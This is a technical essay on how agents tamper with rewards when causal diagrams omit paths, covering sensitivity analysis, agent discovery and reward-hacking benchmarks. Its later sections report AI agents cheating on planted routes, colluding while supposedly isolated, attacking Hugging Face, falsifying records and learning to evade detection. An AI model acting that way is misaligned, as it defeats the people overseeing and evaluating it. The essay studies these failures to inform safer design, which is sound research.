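A made-up recommender shows how behaviour can change as a leak grows. Given users' present tastes, a varied selection of articles earns 100 clicks per 100 users, and a narrow selection earns 99. The narrow selection also changes the tastes of 40 of those users, and the diagram omits the path from changed tastes to later clicks. The leak through that path is 40 times the number of extra clicks each changed user produces.

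| Extra clicks per changed user | Score of varied selection | Score of narrow selection | Task value lost | Users changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 100.2 | 1 | 40 |
| 1 | 100 | 139 | 1 | 40 |

The switch comes at 0.025 extra clicks. Below that point, a tester who watches users' tastes sees no change and so gets no early warning. The harm above that point is the same however large the leak is.

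The change is gradual if the recommender can mix the two selections, but this is not much safer. Let x be the share of articles from the narrow selection, and suppose that the task value is 100 − x² clicks and that 40x users change their tastes. At 0.02 extra clicks per changed user, the recommender maximizes 100 − x² + 0.8x and chooses x = 0.4. It changes the tastes of 16 users, where the all-or-nothing recommender changed none, and loses only 0.16 clicks of task value. Task value is almost flat near the best policy, so even a few extra clicks from changed tastes can move the policy a long way with little loss of task value.

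### A wider search finds a larger leak

The bound requires an ε that covers every policy the agent might consider. Tests measure the leak only for policies someone has tried, and a more capable agent will try more policies.

Suppose an agent examines random plans and picks the one with the highest score. A plan's score is its task value, which is spread evenly between 0 and 2, plus anything it gains through an omitted path. One plan in 1,000 uses an omitted path that adds 3, and one in a million uses another that adds 30. An agent that examines 100 plans will find neither path about 90 per cent of the time, and the plan it picks will usually have a task value close to 2. An agent that examines 10,000 plans will almost certainly find the first path and pick a plan that uses it, since a plan that uses neither path can't score more than 2. An agent that examines ten million plans will almost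 certainly find the second path and pick a plan that uses it.

The bound is useless by then, because it allows a loss of 60 when the task is worth at most 2. The actual loss is still small. About ten of the ten million plans use the stronger path, and the agent picks whichever of those has the highest task value, about 1.8 on average. Someone who measured only the agent's task performance would notice a slight decline.

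Quantilization limits the harm more directly than shrinking the leak does. An agent that picks at random from the best tenth of a trusted policy's plans can't make any plan more than ten times as likely as the trusted policy does. A harmful plan with a probability of one in a million under the trusted policy can therefore rise to at most one in 100,000, however large the leak is. This limit applies when the agent chooses a whole plan at once. If it chooses this way separately at each of six steps, the factors multiply, and a plan can become up to a million times as likely.

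### How statisticians measure an omitted cause

Statisticians have long had to draw conclusions from causal diagrams that may be wrong. They usually worry about an unobserved confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome that the diagram omits. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a confounder would have to be to overturn the conclusion, instead of assuming that there is none.

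Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) develop such an analysis for linear regression in *Making sense of sensitivity*. The omitted variable bias is the difference between the estimate without the confounder and the estimate with it. It equals the confounder's "impact" multiplied by its "imbalance". The impact is how much the outcome differs between people who differ by one unit on the confounder, and the imbalance is how much the confounder differs between treated and untreated people.

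As an example, Cinelli and Hazlett ask whether people injured in attacks on villages in Darfur became more or less willing to make peace. Among 1,276 refugees, injury was associated with an increase of 0.097 on a 0-to-1 index of attitudes, after adjusting for village, gender and other characteristics. But perhaps people in the centre of a village were more likely to be injured and also had different attitudes. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the index by about 0.4 to account for the whole estimate, since 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest that one could argue against such a large difference because these villages were small and fairly homogeneous.

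For confounders that nobody can name, they measure strength by the share of the remaining variation a confounder explains. Let R²_D be that share for the treatment and R²_Y the share for the outcome. Then:

|bias| = √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × (spread of outcome / spread of treatment)

Both spreads are standard deviations of what is left after the regression has adjusted for the observed variables, and for the outcome also for the treatment. The robustness value is the strength that would reduce the estimate to zero if R²_Y and R²_D were equal. It depends only on f, the estimate's t-value divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom:

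robustness value = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

In the Darfur study, f is 4.18/√783, or about 0.149, and the robustness value is 13.9 per cent. A confounder that explains less than this share of both injury and attitudes cannot reduce the estimate to zero, though 7.6 per cent of each would be enough to make it statistically insignificant at the usual 5 per cent level. A confounder that explained all the remaining variation in attitudes would need to explain only 2.2 per cent of the variation in injury to reduce the estimate to zero.

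To judge whether such confounders are plausible, Cinelli and Hazlett compare them with gender, probably the strongest influence on who was attacked within a village. A confounder as strong as gender would leave 77 per cent of the estimate, and one three times as strong would leave 32 per cent. They warn that the comparison needs care, and illustrate this with a simulation in which the true effect was zero and a hidden cause was exactly as strong as an observed one. The regression estimated an effect of 0.5. A common informal comparison with the observed cause suggested that adjusting for the hidden one would still leave 0.31, while their own bound correctly allowed the estimate to fall to zero.

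More data would not have helped. As Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett point out in *sensemakr*, a guide to software for the method, standard errors shrink as a sample grows, but the bias stays constant. Cinelli and Hazlett also reject any universal threshold for the robustness value, because 15 per cent might be reassuring when the researcher knows how the treatment came about and worthless when nobody does. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) still lists the use of such background knowledge as an open problem.

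### Fairness under a wrong graph

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies sensitivity analysis to counterfactual fairness, a guarantee that depends on a causal graph, as guarantees against tampering do. A predictor is counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, such as another race.

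One predictor forecasts the first-year grades of American law students. In the designer's graph, race affects students' earlier grades and their admission test scores, and earlier grades also affect test scores. The designer subtracts from each earlier grade and test score the part predicted from its causes in the graph, then trains the predictor only on the remainders. If the graph is right, race does not influence the remainders, so the predictor is fair.

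Kilbertus and colleagues then suppose that an omitted common cause makes the remainders correlated. For each level of correlation they:

1. fit a second model that includes the correlation;
2. use it to calculate each student's grades and test score had the student been of another race;
3. feed those numbers to the original predictor, which still relies on the designer's graph;
4. average the squared change in its predictions.

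This measure of unfairness rose noticeably as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and noticeably again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small error elsewhere in the model caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the last, so the slow middle part is probably the most informative. A second test, which predicted health from three measures of job satisfaction in a 2014 survey of British health service staff, gave a curve of similar shape.

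In both tests, unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. This suggests that a guarantee based on a slightly wrong graph can still be better than none. But the comparison is not quite equivalent, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured how far the ordinary predictors' predictions were from the fair predictor's, rather than how much they would change with a person's race.

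They also describe, but do not test, a version of the method for cases where only some paths from race are unfair. This version is similar to path-specific objectives. Its predictor uses remainders for variables on the unfair paths and the original values for variables on the fair ones.

### From estimates to agents that optimize

The most useful idea to borrow is the breaking point, which is how strong a missing arrow would have to be to change the agent's choice. A designer can report this number instead of just asserting that the arrow is missing. In the recommender example, the breaking point is 0.025 extra clicks per changed user, and people who know the users can argue about whether an effect that large is plausible. As in regression, collecting more data of the same kind does not make an omitted path weaker.

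A designer could also adapt the fairness experiment by adding an omitted path to a simulation, varying its strength and recording how much the delicate variable changes. Kilbertus and colleagues keep their predictor fixed while they change the model around it, but the designer has to let the agent optimize again at each strength, because a learning agent will adapt to the path once it finds it. A recommender held fixed would go on showing the varied selection, so it would change nobody's tastes at any strength of the path and would look safe.

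Omitted common causes may be less of a problem for an agent's designer than for a statistician. If the agent chooses some of its actions at random, it breaks any link between a hidden cause and those actions, as a randomized trial does. An agent that learns only from old records lacks this protection.

Omitted arrows are worse for an agent, because statistical measures of their strength are averages over existing data. Suppose that ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and that one action in 10,000 happens to trigger a fault that adds 10. The fault explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in reward, well below a robustness value of 13.9 per cent. But an agent that learns to trigger the fault at every step gains an extra 10 each time.

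Gender, a known cause, could serve as a plausible upper limit on confounding in the Darfur study because nobody was searching for a stronger confounder. An optimizing agent does search for stronger paths, so the largest leak that testers have found is only a lower limit on ε.

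## Checking the diagram against the real system

Sensitivity analysis shows how strong a missing arrow would have to be to matter. An experiment can test whether the arrow is missing by changing one part of the real system, holding the rest fixed and observing what responds. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a whole diagram this way, including the labels that mark some nodes as decisions and others as utilities.

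### An agent defined by how it adapts

Their procedure depends on a causal definition of an agent, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A profit-maximizing firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

A reinforcement learning policy that has stopped learning usually won't adapt to changes in its environment. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as the agent, rather than the finished policy. Their tests take a lot of computation as a result, because an experimenter may have to retrain the system after every change.

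Adaptation can be represented by giving each ordinary variable V a mechanism variable, Ṽ, which determines how V depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Changing Ṽ alters every episode, so a learning agent can adapt, whereas changing V alters a single episode and gives the agent no chance to do so.

In one example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the chosen side (X) only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese. Choosing right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 and choosing left with probability 0.3, so the mouse chooses right. If the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slides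 the wrong way, the mouse learns to choose left. The mechanisms that determine U and X (Ũ and X̃) therefore both influence how the mouse chooses (D̃).

The procedure then separates what an agent is after from what it merely uses:

1. For every pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed and change one. Draw an arrow if the other responds.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, W̃ → Ṽ, cut W off from its effects. If Ṽ still responds to W̃, then W matters for its own sake.
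3. Cut V off from its effects instead. If Ṽ stops responding, then V was adapting for the sake of those effects.
4. If W and V pass both tests, label W a utility and V a decision.

The mouse stops caring about the ice once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so position is only a means. U has no effects to cut, so it passes the second step. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, which trained networks do only approximately.

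### Two corrected diagrams

One of these diagrams, from *Agent Incentives*, shows the recommender scored on clicks predicted from users' original opinions. Under this diagram, the recommender can have no instrumental control incentive on users' changed opinions. But Carey and colleagues had warned in 2020 that the click predictor could act as a proxy if the predictor learned from users whose opinions were shifting.

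Kenton and colleagues use mechanism variables to represent this warning in the graph. If people started reacting to content differently, such a predictor would change, and that would change the recommender's policy. The corrected graph therefore has a path from the mechanism of users' opinions to the mechanism of the utility and then to the recommender's decision rule, which means the recommender would be adapting to its own influence on people.

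A designer with a simulator could look for this path by changing how the simulated users react, rebuilding the predictor and retraining the recommender. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the usual graphical analysis is reliable only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of the non-decision nodes. An overseer who learns from an agent's past results violates this condition, because the overseer's rule for giving approval then depends on the agent's behaviour.

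They also correct the diagram of actor-critic training, which showed no incentive to influence the state under the single-agent criterion. Their procedure identifies the critic as a second agent. The critic maximizes −(R − Y)², which is highest when its score, Y, equals the actual reward, R. A change in how the state responds to actions alters the critic's decision rule, which in turn alters the actor's. The single-agent criterion doesn't apply to a diagram with two agents. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and treats the whole system as one agent is also accurate, and it permits an instrumental control incentive on the state.

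### What the experimenter must already know

The procedure finds arrows between variables that someone has listed. Kenton and colleagues offer advice on choosing the variables but no method for discovering them. They also show that the labels depend on the list. If it omits the true utility, the procedure labels the utility's parents as utilities.

Leaving out a variable could hide the problem of the diamond and the camera. Suppose an agent maximizes the camera reading, O, but the experimenter lists only the agent's action and the real diamond, S. If the lens stays clear in every experiment, the agent will adapt to anything that changes how it can move the diamond, so the procedure will label S as the utility, as the designer hoped. If O were on the list, the experimenter could disconnect the camera from the diamond and see that the agent stops adapting to those changes.

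The list must also cover every value of each variable. If taping up a photograph is not among the listed actions, no experiment will show that the agent can change O while S stays the same. The experimenter must be able to measure and set every variable and its mechanism, which nobody can do with a person's opinions.

Confirming that an arrow is absent takes far more work than finding one. A single response proves that an arrow exists, but ruling one out requires testing the suspected cause under every setting of the other variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each possible arrow has 262,144 such settings, and the cause must be switched on and off in each. Faster methods exist, but Kenton and colleagues note that they usually require further assumptions. Each setting also needs repeated trials. If the cause produces its effect one time in a thousand, 1,000 trials will miss it about 37 per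 cent of the time.

The assumptions exclude some strategies that matter for tampering. In one example, two agents each make a choice that affects the other's utility. The first agent could benefit from how the second adapts to its policy, much as an assistant might benefit from how its supervisor adapts, but the procedure wrongly labels the first agent's decision as a chance node. The procedure also merges a human and a robot into one agent if they have the same utility.

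### Routes that testers plant

A more common test puts an agent in an environment with a known way to cheat. In REALab, the opportunities to cheat come from the physics of movable registers, so Kumar and colleagues can measure corruption by comparing what goes into a register with what comes out, however the corruption happened. They have no principled way to tell active tampering from an accident, and recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

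Newer benchmarks for language models mostly plant specific ways to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a mock file system to 21 text games. Depending on the game, it held the solution, a bug in the game's code or the instructions given to an opponent. A program recorded every use of this material. Across 12 models and four kinds of planted cheat, models cheated in an average of 17.2 per cent of runs.

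A clean result on one route was weak evidence about the others. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of runs but edited them in only 5.7 per cent. Two models never cheated in a separate experiment with ten consecutive games of *Wordle*, yet their cheating rates averaged 19.0 and 22.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Models that did cheat in that experiment often took several games to find the route, so a short test could easily have ended before they found it. Once they had, they almost always used it again.

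Cheating also tends to rise with task difficulty. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent across 13 models, and models with rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions. Roth and colleagues also found that cheating rose with difficulty in most cases. This fits the idea of a breaking point, because a harder task lowers the expected score for honest work, so a weaker path can change the agent's choice.

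Tests with planted routes measure how often an agent uses an arrow the tester already knows about. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), for instance, describes a test in which a coding model has permission to rewrite the program that checks its answers. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports reward hacking in 57.1 per cent of runs by seven agents, but states that its three families of task do not cover every way to cheat. A detector built around a fixed list of planted faults will count an agent as honest if the agent exploits a fault nobody planted.

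Planted routes could help estimate how many unplanned routes remain undiscovered. Suppose testers who don't know the locations find eight of ten planted routes and four unplanned ones. If unplanned routes were equally easy to find, there would be about five in total, with one still undiscovered. But they are probably harder to find, since the system's designers missed them, so this estimate is likely to be too low.

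### The gridworlds with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) reran AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small games from 2017, with four language models. Five of the games have an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designer intended. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The table gives the average observed reward followed by the hidden score.

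| Game | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |
| Sokoban | 37.4 / 28.5 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Boat Race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
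| Tomato Watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

In the other four games, the reward and the intended score are the same. All the models did well at Island Navigation and Whisky Gold, averaging between 43.7 and 47.9. They averaged between 22.3 and 38.4 on Friend and Foe, and every model had a negative average on Distributional Shift, which changes the layout.

Only Tomato Watering, the game with the misleading bucket, tests tampering. Three models had a higher observed reward than hidden score, which is consistent with using the bucket. None came near the maximum observed reward of about 55, so they did not fully exploit the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's two scores were identical, which suggests that it never used the bucket.

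These gaps are weak evidence about motives. The prompts described the grid and the possible moves but stated no goal or reward, so a model could score well on the wrong measure without pursuing it. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Good scores can also mislead. In Safe Interruptibility, Qwen3-235B-Thinking let the game shut it down because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. A tester who saw only the score would have concluded that the model accepted interruption.

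The researchers also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games. In Boat Race, the two larger models learned to step back and forth over one rewarding tile. Their observed reward reached about 22, while their hidden score stayed near 0 out of a possible total of about 50. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed a similar failure in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. Tomato Watering was not among the four games, so the study doesn't show how training affects tampering.

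The training results suggest that a test can find no tampering even when a tampering route exists. These models settled on the first rewarding strategy they found and stopped exploring. If they had found an honest strategy first, they might never have tried tampering.

### A path between isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

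No report shows that these systems used current-reward-function optimization, path-specific objectives or decoupled approval, so the incident isn't evidence about whether those designs work. It does suggest that designers may not foresee every path, because a diagram based on OpenAI's intentions would have had no arrow from one agent to another, and the real system had one. We can't estimate how often such omissions occur from a single incident that drew attention because something went wrong.

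Communication also makes a rare discovery more important. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of finding some route to the reward. At least one will find it about 63 per cent of the time. If the agents can talk to each other, all 10,000 can then use the route, instead of only the one that found it.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. METR reports that they did extensive research on altering their own records to get past this check. An agent can therefore still do harm by trying to use a path that exists only in its causal model, because its attempts affect other things.

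### What each remedy costs

Designers can compensate for an incomplete diagram by combining designs, so that one blocks a path the other doesn't account for. They could collect ratings through decoupled approval, train a reward function on them and then have a planning agent use that function under current-reward-function optimization. Decoupling would limit corruption of the ratings during training, and the fixed function would remove the direct gain from changing the reward later. But if the supervisor and the agent rely on the same camera, neither design blocks tampering by covering the lens.

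Whether an agent tampers can depend on how the designer combines the scores. Suppose an honest plan scores 6 under both of two designs, while a tampering plan scores 30 under the design that omits a path and 0 under the other. An agent that maximizes the average score will tamper, because 15 is more than 6, but one that ranks plans by their lower score will choose the honest plan. The drawback of the second rule is that a low score under either design can rule out a useful plan, such as asking someone to step aside.

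The benefit of using two designs also depends on whether they fail together. If each design's diagram has a 10 per cent chance of omitting a usable path and the errors are independent, both designs will fail 1 per cent of the time. If the second design fails in half of the cases where the first does, both will fail 5 per cent of the time. Shared errors are likely when the same people draw both diagrams from the same list of variables.

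A designer who is unsure about a variable can treat it as delicate, but this may also cut legitimate effects and leave the agent little to optimize. It also doesn't help with variables that nobody has listed.

Engineers can use physical isolation to make a missing arrow in the diagram true of the real system. Kumar and colleagues give the example of robots that work in a separate area from the computers that calculate their rewards. Isolation can block many routes at once without anyone having to identify them, but it also restricts what the agent can do, and a connection that the agent needs for its task may carry other influences. Training only on data collected in advance also prevents the agent's actions from influencing its feedback, but Kumar and colleagues expect real systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which would restore that influence. Saying that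 a system is isolated is itself a causal claim that engineers have to test, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

Finally, designers can update the diagram after a surprise. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Meanwhile, the developer must either stop using the system or keep running it with a diagram known to be wrong. Investigators also need reliable evidence, but METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale, and some activity was missing from its data. If a developer adds a penalty for the newly discovered path and retrains the agent, the agent may learn to avoid detection instead, as one did in REALab.

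A capable agent may still find a route that no test covered. If 1,000 independent runs contain no tampering, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent for that agent under those conditions. This bound does not apply to a stronger agent, or to the same agent after further training. Testers can imitate the search they are worried about by rewarding a strong agent for finding new routes, but that search is itself dangerous, as when agents taking part in a test attacked Hugging Face.

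Isolation is the best answer to this objection, because cutting a connection removes even the routes through it that nobody has thought of. Isolating a program that computes a reward is much easier than isolating a supervisor the agent has to talk to.
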